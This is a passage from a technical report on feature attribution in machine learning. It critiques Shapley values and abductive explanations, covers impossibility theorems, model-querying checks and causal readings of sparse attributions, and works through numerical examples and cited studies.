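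The attribution is perfectly sparse, but it highlights the wrong feature for anyone who wants a guarantee, because holding x1 at 1 fixes the prediction and holding x2 at 1 does not. A keep-and-remove test would reveal this error, since keeping x1 alone reproduces the prediction.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that such examples do not depend on discrete features. It gives a continuous model of two real-valued features in which x1 alone again guarantees the prediction, but x2 gets all the credit.

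### Changing the value function

Létoffé and colleagues (2024) blame the value function, so they keep Shapley's rule and replace the average output with quantities that depend only on whether the prediction stays the same. One is the probability that it stays the same. Another sets v(S) to 1 if S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. The table applies the three value functions to the examples above, counting two outputs as the same only if they are equal.

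| Value function | Two-feature model at (1, 1): x1, x2 | Classifier at (1, 1, 1): x1, x2, x3 | Classifier at (1, 0, 1): x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0, 0.25 | 0, 0.375, 0.125 | −0.25, −0.375, 0.125 |
| Probability of the same output | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.375, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.375, −0.125 |
| Guarantee (1 or 0) | 1, 0 | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The probability version corrects the scores for the two-feature model but not for the classifier. The classifier has only two possible outputs, so its average output is already the probability of one of them, and the scores stay the same or change sign. The guarantee version corrects the scores in all three cases, and Létoffé and colleagues prove that it gives a feature a score of zero exactly when that feature is irrelevant.

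They also tested the probability version on six small decision trees, each with more than two possible outputs, from earlier critiques. The ordinary SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 instances, and the modified software did so for none. These trees had already served as examples of the problem, so 43 in 112 is not an estimate of how often it occurs in practice.

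Both replacements ignore how far the output moves. If the two-feature model returned 1,000 instead of 1.5, its scores in the last two rows would stay the same. Létoffé and colleagues consider it desirable that the scores don't depend on the output values. This suits a classifier whose classes have no order, but an analyst explaining why a predicted price is high needs to know the amounts.

For a numerical output, relevance also depends on a tolerance. The 2024 paper treats outputs that differ by at most 0.5 as the same. By that rule, 1.5 counts as the same as 1, so holding x2 fixed would also guarantee the prediction and x2 would be relevant, contrary to what the paper reports. The 2026 overview requires equal outputs for this example, which removes the inconsistency.

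### Relevance and average contribution

A Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Logical relevance concerns which features can guarantee this prediction. A feature can matter for one and not the other, so the two can disagree without either being wrong.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) addresses a milder defence, that the sign of a value explains why an irrelevant feature gets credit. It argues that an irrelevant feature has no role in determining or changing the prediction. That is true in the logical sense, but x3 does affect the output in half of the cases that the Shapley value compares with (1, 0, 1).

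Relevance can also mislead, because the guarantee has to cover inputs that never occur. Suppose a lender uses the earlier model with two identical copies of a debt column, f = x1 − 5 × |x2 − x3|, and approves scores of at least 0.5. For an applicant with x1 = 1 and a debt of 0.8, the Shapley values gave all the credit to x1, which is right for real applicants. But if each input can take any value between 0 and 1, fixing x1 and one copy of debt doesn't guarantee approval, because a different value in the other copy could push the score below 0.5. The only abductive explanation therefore contains all three features. This makes both debt features relevant, but their Shapley values of zero better describe how the model treats real applicants.

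The criticism still applies to a common reading of Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that researchers in early work on Shapley explanations promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a value of zero, and that many users also assume a feature with a value of zero has no influence. Neither claim holds if influence means logical relevance.

More recent papers have mostly proposed other scores. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) criticizes the guarantee version as too coarse and offers an alternative. The complaint is reasonable, since a set that keeps the prediction for 99% of inputs gets the same value, zero, as the empty set. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is about explaining database query answers, accepts the criticism of SHAP and suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value. *Null importance*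 (2026) is closer to a defence. It argues that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the value function, and notes that a feature can add nothing when all the others are present yet still contribute to smaller coalitions.

Létoffé and colleagues made the strongest demand in their 2026 overview, writing that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. Their examples don't support a demand that broad. Studies that used SHAP to decide which features a prediction depends on may well need to be reassessed, but studies that only reported how predictions differ from the average do not.

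### Counting features in 5G intrusion alerts

In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) compared the two approaches on XGBoost classifiers they trained to detect attacks in three datasets of mobile-network traffic. For each of 268 correct alerts, they computed SHAP values and one abductive explanation. They computed the abductive explanations with VoTE-XAI, a tool for tree ensembles that releases features one at a time, as in the procedure above, and proves at each step whether the alert still holds.

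| Dataset | Features | Features with positive SHAP credit | Features in one abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD (denial of service and port scans) | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA (attacks on network signalling) | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP (attacks on session control) | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that the logic-based explanations are sparser. The counts are accurate, but they measure different things. The SHAP count includes every feature with positive credit, however small, and leaves out those with negative credit. The logic-based count includes only enough features to guarantee the alert, and it covers just one of many possible explanations, of which the tool found hundreds for some alerts.

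The earlier eight-feature score shows how much such counts can differ for the same model. All eight features have positive credit, but the largest four (0.50, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05) add up to exactly the approval cutoff of 0.90, so they form an abductive explanation. The largest two and the smallest four (0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01) also form one. An abductive explanation of this approval can have four, five or six features, depending on the order of removal, and all eight features are relevant.

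It would be fairer to compare the number of features with non-zero SHAP values to the number that appear in at least one abductive explanation. Alternatively, one could test the sparse attribution directly by counting how many of the top SHAP features the analyst must hold fixed to guarantee the alert.

The two methods also disagreed about which features matter. In the 5G-NIDD data, all of SHAP's top-ranked features appeared in abductive explanations, but some features in those explanations were not among SHAP's top-ranked. For one type of port scan, the time-to-live value of returning packets appeared in 97% of the abductive explanations but had an average SHAP value of zero. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani regard this as a limitation of SHAP, and note that other researchers recognise some of the features SHAP ignored as signs of an attack. But a guarantee may need such a feature only to exclude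 combinations of values that no real traffic has, as with the copied debt column. Checking whether those combinations occur in the traffic data would help show whether that is the case here.

### Sets that keep the decision with a stated probability

A guarantee can require many features just to exclude rare cases. A weaker requirement is that the decision stays the same with a probability of, say, 90% when the chosen features keep their values and the others vary. This probability is called the same-decision probability, and Amoukou and Brunel have used it to define sufficient explanations. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the same as the "probability of the same output" in the table of value functions.

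Suppose a lender approves an applicant if x1 is 1 and fewer than two of ten warning flags are set. The instance has x1 = 1 and no flags set. An abductive explanation needs ten features, x1 and nine of the flags, because any two flags left free could both be set. But if each flag is set for 1% of applicants, independently of the others, fixing only x1 preserves the approval with probability 99.6%, so an explanation that tolerates a small chance of error needs just that one feature.

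The reference distribution matters here too, even though the model and the instance are unchanged. If each flag is equally likely to be set or not, as assumed in the papers by Huang, Marques-Silva and Létoffé, fixing x1 alone preserves the approval with a probability of about 1%. Fixing x1 and all but two flags raises this to 75%, so reaching 90% requires fixing x1 and nine flags, as many features as the full guarantee requires.

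When features are correlated, a sufficient explanation can also include features the model never uses. In the hiring example, the algorithm hires exactly the strong applicants, and 80% of men are strong. If we keep "male" and draw the other feature conditional on it, a strong man keeps his offer with 80% probability, so being male would count as a sufficient explanation at a required level of 75%. With marginal draws, the probability is 50%, which is below that level.

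A neighbourhood can make the set even shorter. In the version of the hiring example with whole-row weights, suppose each mismatch with the strong man divides a reference case's weight by ten. Strong applicants then make up 97% of the neighbourhood, so the empty set is sufficient for the offer at the 90% level. It is sufficient only because nearly all the comparison cases get the same decision, so an analyst should report the same-decision probability of the empty set next to that of the chosen features.

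Probabilistic sets are also harder to search for. Adding a feature to a set that guarantees a prediction can't break the guarantee, but adding one to a probabilistic set can lower its same-decision probability. In the three-feature classifier at (1, 1, 1), keeping x3 preserves the output with 75% probability, but keeping both x1 and x3 preserves it with 50% probability. A procedure that starts with all the features and stops when it can't release any single one may therefore miss a smaller set.

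### Which models allow a proof

To prove that a set is sufficient, the software must rule out every counterexample. This is easy for a single decision tree, where the software checks that every leaf an input could still reach gives the same prediction. Efficient algorithms also exist for linear classifiers and some other simple families. For more complex models the problem is usually NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the model's size. Vidal and Ferry caution that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice, and report that leading solvers for one major class of optimisation problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

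Finding one explanation is much easier than finding them all. In the 5G study, VoTE-XAI took about 0.002 seconds or less per alert to find one, compared with about 0.03 seconds for SHAP. Finding all of them took up to nine seconds per alert on the 92-feature data. On the 478-feature data it took about 17 hours on average for a single type of attack, so Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani imposed a one-hour limit. Deciding whether a feature is relevant can be similarly hard, because it may belong to an explanation the search has not reached.

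Shapley scores based on guarantees are hard to compute for the same reason. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. For complex models, their tool nuSHAP therefore estimates the scores and checks each set only against a sample of inputs. A set that passes may still fail on an input outside the sample. For example, if the sample is the training data and no other row has the instance's exact income, income alone passes as sufficient because there are no other rows to check.

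The 2026 overview compares nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets. Their agreement varies more than the overview's finding of "essentially no correlation" suggests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the top five features was zero for images of handwritten digits but 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris data. Low overlap would be unsurprising anyway, because the two scores measure different things.

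An analyst who already has a short list can skip most of this computation, because one query can test whether the listed features guarantee the prediction. If they do not, the solver returns a counterexample, an input that shares the listed values but gets a different prediction. The analyst can then judge whether that input could really occur. It is a reason to lengthen the list if it resembles a real applicant, but not if it contains two conflicting copies of the same debt.

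## Checking how the model responds to small changes in a feature

With a guarantee, the analyst knows which features can be held fixed to keep the prediction. Many readers of an attribution instead want to know how the model's output would change if one feature changed slightly. They tend to assume that a feature with large credit has a strong local effect, that positive credit means raising the feature would raise the output, and that a feature with no credit can be ignored.

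In a linear model, a feature's marginal credit and its distance from the average together determine its coefficient, unless that distance is zero, as it was for the steeper feature in an earlier example. For more flexible models, the credit may contain no information about the local effect.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* for every attribution method that is complete (another word for efficient) and linear (meaning it satisfies the linearity axiom). Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. They call the reference distribution the baseline.

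The theorem treats reading an attribution as a statistical test. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the output rises as a feature increases over a stated interval around the instance. The analyst sees the attribution, but not the model, and applies some rule to decide. The rule has two success rates:

- Sensitivity: the probability of concluding that the output rises when it does.
- Specificity: the probability of concluding that it does not rise when it does not.

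Sensitivity and specificity are both worst cases over all the models the analyst considers possible. An analyst who ignores the attribution and answers "it rises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on the attribution can exceed that sum.

The theorem requires that the class of possible models be moderately rich and that the baseline put some weight outside the interval of interest. Neural networks easily satisfy the first assumption, but linear models do not.

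### Three models with the same credit

A small example, constructed for this report, shows how the proof works. The only feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 in the reference population. The instance has the value 5, and the analyst cares about the interval from 4 to 6. Across that interval, one possible model is flat, another rises linearly and a third falls linearly. On either side of the interval, each model's output changes linearly until it reaches 0, at feature values 2 and 8, and stays at 0 beyond them.

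| Model | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Output at 6 | Average output | Credit at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rising | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Falling | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With only one feature, any method that satisfies completeness gives it a credit of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in all three models. A rule based only on this credit must therefore return "it rises" with the same probability p for each model. It is right about the rising model with probability p and about each of the other two with probability 1 − p, which is no better than guessing.

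You can't tell the local shape from the size or sign of the credit either. If the output far from the instance is 0.5 instead of 0, the credit is 0 in all three models, and if that output is 1, the credit is −0.3 in all three.

Because Shapley values are linear, the argument extends to many features. Suppose a model adds the outputs of eight functions of this kind, one for each of eight features with the same distribution. Each feature then gets the credit of its own function. With far outputs of about −0.33 for the first feature and 0.48 for the last, their credits are 0.50 and 0.01, the largest and smallest in the eight-feature list. But the first function could be flat near the instance and the last one rising, so that moving the first feature by 1 leaves the score unchanged, while moving the last by 1 changes it by 0.2, twenty times that feature's credit.

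### Recourse, spurious features and the average case

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks as well as to describing local behaviour. One is algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a better outcome. The analyst has to distinguish the rising model from the falling one. Someone who took the credit of 0.3 as a reason to raise the feature from 5 to 6 would gain 0.2 under the first model and lose 0.2 under the second. (This concerns only the model's output, not the effects of changing the feature in the world.)

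The other task is to identify spurious features, which the model should not use, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. To do this for local behaviour, the analyst has to distinguish the flat model from the other two, but the credit is again the same for all three. A feature that the model never uses always gets a marginal credit of zero, so a non-zero credit that is not due to sampling error proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, though possibly not near this instance.

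*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), the preprint of the same work, also contains an average-case result, which matters because ordinary models may not behave like the worst case. The small example shows how an average case can be just as bad. If the nine combinations of local shape and far output are equally likely, each local shape still has a probability of one third after we see the credit.

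Experiments are needed to tell whether trained models are anything like this. If most of the models a lender might build are nearly linear in income, the sign of income's attribution will usually show whether raising income raises or lowers the prediction, provided we know whether the applicant's income is above or below average. The preprint includes experiments on eight datasets alongside its proofs. It concludes that users should first define the task concretely, and that repeatedly evaluating the model can then outperform many complex attribution methods.

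### Does a neighbourhood help?

Neighbourhood values seem a natural solution, because the problem comes from the model's behaviour far from the instance. The analysis below applies the theorem to these values and is not from the paper.

The weight exp(−distance²/σ²) is small for distant cases but never zero. If the reference population has cases outside the interval, they get some weight, so the theorem's assumption about the baseline still holds at every bandwidth. The bandwidth only changes how extreme a model must be to exploit that weight.

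Suppose two models behave differently between 4 and 6, and this makes their neighbourhood averages differ by 0.05. To have the same credit, they must offset this by also differing outside the interval, by 0.05 divided by the weight there.

| Bandwidth | Weight outside the interval | Average difference needed there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 10.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.0002% | about 21,000 |

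If the output is a probability, two models can't differ by more than 1 at any point, so at a bandwidth of 0.5, behaviour outside the interval could hide a difference of at most about 0.005. In an appendix, Bilodeau and colleagues make the related point that the slopes their construction needs grow as the weight outside the interval shrinks.

There is some evidence that a model's behaviour away from the data has less influence on neighbourhood values, as the calculation suggests. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested a deliberately deceptive model on the Compas reoffending data. The model used only race when an input looked real, and used an unrelated column when an input looked like a mixture of two cases. For ten randomly chosen people, the unrelated column had no effect on the neighbourhood values at a bandwidth of 0.5, and race received a larger share of the credit than under KernelSHAP.

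An analyst could go further and cut the neighbourhood off, using only reference cases between 4 and 6. The credit then depends only on the model's outputs inside the interval, so the assumption fails and the theorem no longer applies. (With several features, the cutoff has to apply to each one. Choosing a fixed number of nearest cases doesn't ensure this, since some of them may lie outside the interval.)

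But the credit can be uninformative even when the theorem does not apply. The rising and falling models are mirror images around the instance, and the flat model is their average. Any reference distribution symmetric around 5 therefore gives all three the same credit, at every bandwidth and with or without a cutoff. With the cutoff at 4 and 6, the credit is zero for all three.

A one-sided comparison does separate the three models. If the reference cases lie only between 4 and 5, the credits are 0 for the flat model, 0.1 for the rising one and −0.1 for the falling one. This works because the three models are straight lines there. If a model went up and down between 4 and 5, the changes could still cancel in the average.

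Conditional values don't solve the problem either. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that these values can fail to distinguish between correlated features even when the model is more sensitive to one than the other. For example, suppose f = 3 × x1 + x2 and the two features are always equal, with averages of zero. At (1, 1), each feature gets a conditional credit of 2. The credits are equal because keeping either feature reveals the other, even though the slope for x1 is three times the slope for x2.

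### Replies and later work

The most direct defence of attributions is that they were never meant to measure slopes. Sarpong and Commey take roughly this position on baselines. They note that, for the same model and input, integrated gradients can give most features opposite signs depending on whether the baseline is zero or the average values. In their view, this is a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the attribution as canonical. That is fair, and the credit of 0.3 above is a correct answer to how the prediction differs from the average, but it doesn't tell a reader what happens at 6.

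The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* (XAI is short for explainable AI) gives a more general defence. It argues that a scenario in which a method causes harm is no reason to abandon the method, and that judging whether explanation methods do more harm than good requires a representative sample of their actual uses. The post does not discuss the theorem, but its point about sampling applies to any worst-case result. The same point also weakens the defenders' case, because they have no such sample.

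Since then, theoretical work has mainly asked which models an explanation can tell us about. According to a statistics blog post by Jessica (2023), *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it*, a 2023 talk by Ulrike von Luxburg anticipated the answer. Shapley values recover the parts of a model exactly when it is a sum of one-feature functions. Extended versions with interaction terms do the same for more complex models if they include interactions as large as the model's largest. But the list of terms soon becomes too long to read. Twenty features, with interactions of up to five features, give 21,699 possible terms.

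In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into theorems. They start with all the models the user considers possible, keep those that make the observed prediction, and then keep only those that also have the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the second step reduces the complexity of the set, measured by how well its models can fit random labels.

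By this standard, marginal SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at an instance depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the instance. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of other points using leaves so small that they contain no such inputs. Trees required to have particular SHAP values can therefore fit random labels as well as trees without that requirement. The values become informative if the user knows the tree's maximum depth.

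Günther and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, for complex models, these explanations provide no tangible information whatsoever. They count an explanation as informative only if it makes the set of possible models less complex. Even when SHAP values don't do that, anyone who has them and the prediction can calculate the model's average output, by efficiency. Gradients are also uninformative by this definition when the model could be any differentiable function, yet a gradient gives the exact slope at the instance. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution can answer one stated question, which seems the more useful test for someone who has such a question.

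The 2025 paper suggests a practical improvement: attaching a stability guarantee to the explanation. The developer would certify that, for any two inputs within a radius r of the instance, the explanations differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. For example, if the gradient explanation of a one-feature model is a slope of 0.2, with r = 1 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee implies that raising the feature by 1 raises the output by between 0.15 and 0.25, which the gradient alone could not establish.

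Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that, in general, no single attribution method can be both robust, meaning that small changes in the input never cause large changes in the credits, and recourse sensitive, meaning that the credits point to a change that would help. Suppose a rule approves values of −1 or below and 1 or above, and people can move by at most 1. Someone at −0.1 must go down to be approved, and someone at 0.1 must go up. If the credit changes gradually from negative to positive, it is zero somewhere in between, where it points in neither direction although a helpful change exists. One remedy the paper suggests is to report several attributions.

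The theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*, whose control experiment was described earlier, is about ranking correlated features when several good models disagree about the order. It does not address how a single model responds to a change in a feature.

### Querying the model

An analyst who can run the model can turn the earlier query of a single feature into a systematic test. The analyst must first state the range of the change and the smallest change in output that matters. The steps are then:

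1. Keep every other feature at the instance's value, and set the chosen feature to a series of evenly spaced values across the range, including both ends.
2. Record the largest rise and the largest fall in the output.
3. Repeat for every feature.
4. Vary the features in pairs, to find joint effects.

For the step function (2 × x2² if x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise) at x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 2, the queries give:

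| Feature and range | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| x1 from 0.5 to 2.5 | 8 | 8 |
| x1 from −0.5 to 3.5 | −4 | 8 |
| x2 from 1 to 3 | 2 | 18 |

The neighbourhood attribution gave x1 9% of the credit at a bandwidth of 1. The queries show that this is because the output stays the same when x1 changes by up to one unit, but drops by 12 within two units.

The number of queries needed depends on how quickly the output can change. If its slope is at most L and the queries are a distance s apart, the output between two neighbouring queries can exceed the higher of their two outputs by at most L × s/2. For a maximum slope of 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the queries can be 0.1 apart, so 21 are enough to cover a range of 2. Without a limit on the slope, no finite number of queries can rule out a narrow spike between two of them, so the analyst should report the spacing.

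This check can be exact for models made of decision trees. When the other features are fixed, the output can change only where the chosen feature crosses a threshold used in one of the trees, so one query in each gap between thresholds covers the whole range.

When several features vary at once, the analyst can query the model at random points in the range instead. If the output changes by more than the tolerance in 5% of the range, 59 random queries have a 95% chance of finding at least one such change. If it does so in only 1% of the range, the analyst needs 299 queries for the same chance.

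Random queries are less likely to land near an end of the range than near a value in the middle. At an end, half of the surrounding values fall outside the range, which halves the chance of a nearby query for each feature involved. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for repeated queries, but their proof for several features assumes that the largest change is not at an end. The largest change is often there, because an output that only rises or only falls always changes most at an end. The analyst should therefore always query the ends as well.

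Direct queries usually take little compute. With 11 features and 21 values each, varying one feature at a time takes 231 model evaluations, and a full grid for all 55 pairs takes 24,255. The neighbourhood calculation described earlier took about 205,000 for the same number of features. For models with hundreds of features, testing each feature in a pair only at the two ends and the middle of its range reduces the number of evaluations to nine per pair, though it can miss changes in between.

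Queries can also produce off-manifold inputs, as removing one of the two copies of the debt column did. Features that always change together in the data should therefore change together in the queries.

### Checking the features that the attribution leaves out

These queries are most useful for testing the features missing from a sparse attribution. If the analyst reports the top two of the eight features, varying each of the other six on its own shows whether the list omits a feature with a strong local effect, as it would if the last feature had the rising function described above. The pairs tested should include some with one omitted and one listed feature and some with two omitted features.

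The analyst can then vary all six omitted features together. If 59 random combinations all leave the output within the tolerance, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the combinations in the stated ranges would move it outside the tolerance. This test can still miss the combination that changes the output most. Suppose the model is linear and each omitted feature can move the output by up to 0.1 in either direction. The largest joint rise is then 0.6, but a random combination comes within 0.1 of that rise only about once in 46,000 draws. Testing every combination of the features' lowest and highest values finds the largest rise in 64 queries.

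If an omitted feature turns out to have a strong effect, it belongs in a separate list of features to which the prediction is sensitive, with the range tested and the largest change observed. Adding it to the list of credits would be a mistake, because its credit is still small.

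## Deciding whether a sparse explanation supports a causal claim

Querying a model shows how its output changes when an analyst enters a different value for a feature, but people who read an attribution often want to know what would happen if they changed the feature itself. The attribution alone can't show this. Even if a blood marker accounts for nearly all of a patient's predicted risk, lowering the marker might not help the patient.

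### Three causal claims

"This feature matters" can stand for any of three claims:

| Claim | What someone changes | What responds | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input effect | the value entered into the model | the model's output | queries of the model |
| Prediction effect | the feature in the world | the model's output | the model, plus knowledge of how the change would alter the other inputs |
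| Outcome effect | the feature in the world | the outcome that the model predicts | an experiment, or observational data with defensible assumptions about causes |

Input effects are the easiest to establish because the analyst can experiment on the model directly, as researchers did when they edited learned features inside GPT-2. Prediction effects matter to people who want a different decision from the model, such as loan applicants, and outcome effects matter to people who want to change the outcome itself, such as doctors.

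For the same feature, some of the three claims can be true and others false. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which two features, G and C, predict diabetes, and high values of C receive negative credit although C does not lower the risk. In a simple version, a blood sugar reading G is the sum of the severity of a person's diabetes and C, the rise caused by a recent meal. The two parts are independent and average zero. The model G − C then equals the severity. If a healthy person has just eaten and both G and C equal 1, the credits are 1 for G and −1 for C.

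The input effect of C is negative, because raising the entered value by 1 lowers the output by 1. But eating a larger meal would raise C and G together, leaving both the prediction and the severity unchanged. *cc-Shapley* calls a feature like C a suppressor. It adds that other features with negative credit do lower the outcome, so the sign of the credit does not distinguish them from suppressors.

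### A proxy that receives all the credit

A feature can get all the credit for a prediction without affecting the outcome. Suppose the severity of an illness, Z, is unmeasured and has a standard normal distribution. It determines Y, the length of a patient's hospital stay relative to the average, so Y = Z. The only recorded feature is a blood marker, X, which equals Z plus independent normal noise with variance 0.25. X has variance 1.25 and covariance 1 with Y, so the best prediction of Y from X is X/1.25 = 0.8X.

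For a patient with X = 2, the prediction is 1.6 and the average prediction is 0, so X receives a credit of 1.6. This credit is correct for the model, and X would pass the tests in the earlier sections because keeping X is enough to determine the prediction, removing it returns the prediction to the average, and X has 100% of the credit at every bandwidth.

But suppose doctors act on the attribution by giving a drug that lowers the marker by 1 without treating the illness. The drug lowers the prediction by 0.8 and leaves the stay unchanged. If every patient took it, the predictions would be 0.8 too low on average, and the model's mean squared error would rise from 0.20 to 0.84.

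More data of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Suppose instead that the marker lengthens the stay, with Y = 0.8 × X plus independent normal noise with a variance of 0.2, and X still has a variance of 1.25. X and Y then have the same joint distribution as before, so the best model and its attributions are also the same, but lowering the marker by 1 now shortens the stay by 0.8.

*Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) relates Shapley values to conditional independence, which many methods use to look for causes in data. Independence tests do not help here either, because X and Y are equally dependent in both cases.

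A small experiment would settle whether the marker affects the length of stay. Suppose researchers lower the marker by one unit in 50 randomly chosen patients and leave it alone in another 50. The difference in average stay should be 0.8 if the marker affects the stay and 0 if it does not, with a standard error of about 0.2. If researchers knew to measure Z and were able to, they could also regress Y on X and Z together, and the coefficient on X would be zero.

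### A cause that receives no credit

A feature with no credit can still influence the model's output through another feature. Suppose X1 causes X2, as the amount of salt a person eats might affect their blood pressure. Both features average zero, X2 equals X1 plus independent noise, and the model outputs X2. At the instance (2, 3), the marginal credits are 0 for X1 and 3 for X2.

The attribution is perfectly sparse and correctly describes the input effects. But if the person ate enough salt to raise X1 by 1, X2 would also rise by 1, and so would the prediction. Anyone who ignores X1 because it gets zero credit would miss a way to change the prediction.

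If X2 caused X1 instead, changing X1 would not affect the prediction. The marginal credits would still be 0 and 3, because they don't depend on the direction of causation.

### Why a short list is easy to misread

A list of two credited features can look as if it identifies the causes of an outcome, whereas a list of forty small credits looks like a summary of the model. The short list can mislead, in part because one feature can stand in for several correlated ones. Suppose the length of a hospital stay equals a variable Z with variance 1, and each of five markers equals Z plus its own independent noise with variance 0.25. The best model with all five markers gives each a coefficient of 0.19 and explains 95% of the variance in hospital stays. A model with only one marker still explains 80%. A training method that penalises extra features may therefore keep just one, and which one it keeps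 can depend on chance. That marker then gets all the credit, though none of the five affects the stay.

A short list can also include a consequence of the outcome and leave out its cause. Suppose A is a person's exposure to a pollutant, with a variance of 1. Lung damage, Y, equals A plus noise with a variance of 1. A symptom score, W, equals Y plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The best prediction of the damage is 0.2 × A + 0.8 × W, because symptoms predict it more precisely than exposure does. If A and W both equal 1, W gets 80% of the credit. A list limited to one feature would include the symptom score and leave out exposure, the only recorded cause, even though relieving the symptoms would not repair the lungs.

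An attribution also does not show that a cause is missing from the data, because efficiency ensures that the credits leave no unexplained remainder. In a simulation of college admissions in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, unrecorded referrals helped more men than women to get in. Gender affected admission only through the choice of department and these referrals. The trained model still relied on gender after accounting for department, because gender carried information about the missing referrals.

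People may be less critical of a short list of features if it matches what they already believe. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites fieldwork with a corporate data science team. Managers there decided a model was useful based entirely on its list of important features, some of which matched their business intuition. In the proxy example, a doctor who already suspected the marker would find the attribution convincing.

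### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values as measures of how the inputs affect the output. They distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can change an entry without changing the person. Setting some entries by hand does not change the distribution of the others, so the average output after this intervention is exactly the marginal v(S).

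The only causal assumption Janzing and colleagues make is that an algorithm's inputs cause its output. They make no claim about causes outside the computer, where the predicted quantity may be a cause of the features.

The argument is sound, but the experiments add little support for it. In linear models, marginal Shapley values came closer than conditional ones to each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. But that product is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the comparison favored marginal values by construction.

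Sarpong and Commey describe the marginal value as how much the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value. They add that using it for causal reasoning implicitly assumes that the features can change independently. Someone can change one entry in a form without changing the others, but a person's weight and blood pressure rarely change independently.

Their description is also a little too simple. In the earlier example of max(x1, x2, x3) with all three inputs at 1, setting any one of them to 0 doesn't change the output, yet each has a credit of 1/3. As Kumar and colleagues explain, the effect of changing one input alone is only one of the contributions that a Shapley value averages.

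Kumar and colleagues doubt that these averages can guide action. In one of their examples, a score equals 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a standard normal distribution. A person with x = 1 gets a credit of 2, but raising x further would not help, because the person already has the highest possible score. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values may help start an investigation but doubt that the values directly answer any specific question about a model.

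An analyst can identify the causes of an output using definitions designed for that purpose. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (Bertossi, 2023) calls something a counterfactual cause if changing it alone changes the result. If other changes have to come first, it may still be an actual cause, with a responsibility score of 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. In the max example, each input has a responsibility of 1/3 because the other two must fall to 0 before it makes a difference. These definitions can also apply to causes in the world, but an analyst who changes only the entries can establish only input effects.

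### Adding causal knowledge to the attribution

Two methods use knowledge of how the features affect one another. *Asymmetric Shapley values* restricts the orders in which features enter a coalition, for example by placing known causes before their effects. The resulting values satisfy every axiom except symmetry. The paper computes these values with the conditional value function.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the orders and changes the value function instead. It defines v(S) as the average output if someone set the features in S to the instance's values and the absent features responded as a causal graph predicts. In the salt example, setting salt to 2 raises the expected blood pressure to 2, so v is 2 when only X1 is in the coalition. It is 3 whenever X2 is in the coalition. X1 therefore adds 2 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second, which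 averages to 1 and leaves 2 for X2.

The next table applies formulas from Heskes and colleagues to the same instance under four explanations for the correlation. Each cell gives the credits for X1 and X2. The last row combines the causal value function with restricted orders.

| Method | X1 causes X2 | X2 causes X1 | A hidden cause affects both | Each affects the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
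| Conditional | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 2, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Causal | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Asymmetric causal | 2, 1 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |

Marginal and conditional credits are the same in every column. Asymmetric conditional values give X1 a credit of 1 when a hidden cause affects both features, although changing X1 would not change the prediction. The two causal versions give X1 credit only when changing it would change the prediction.

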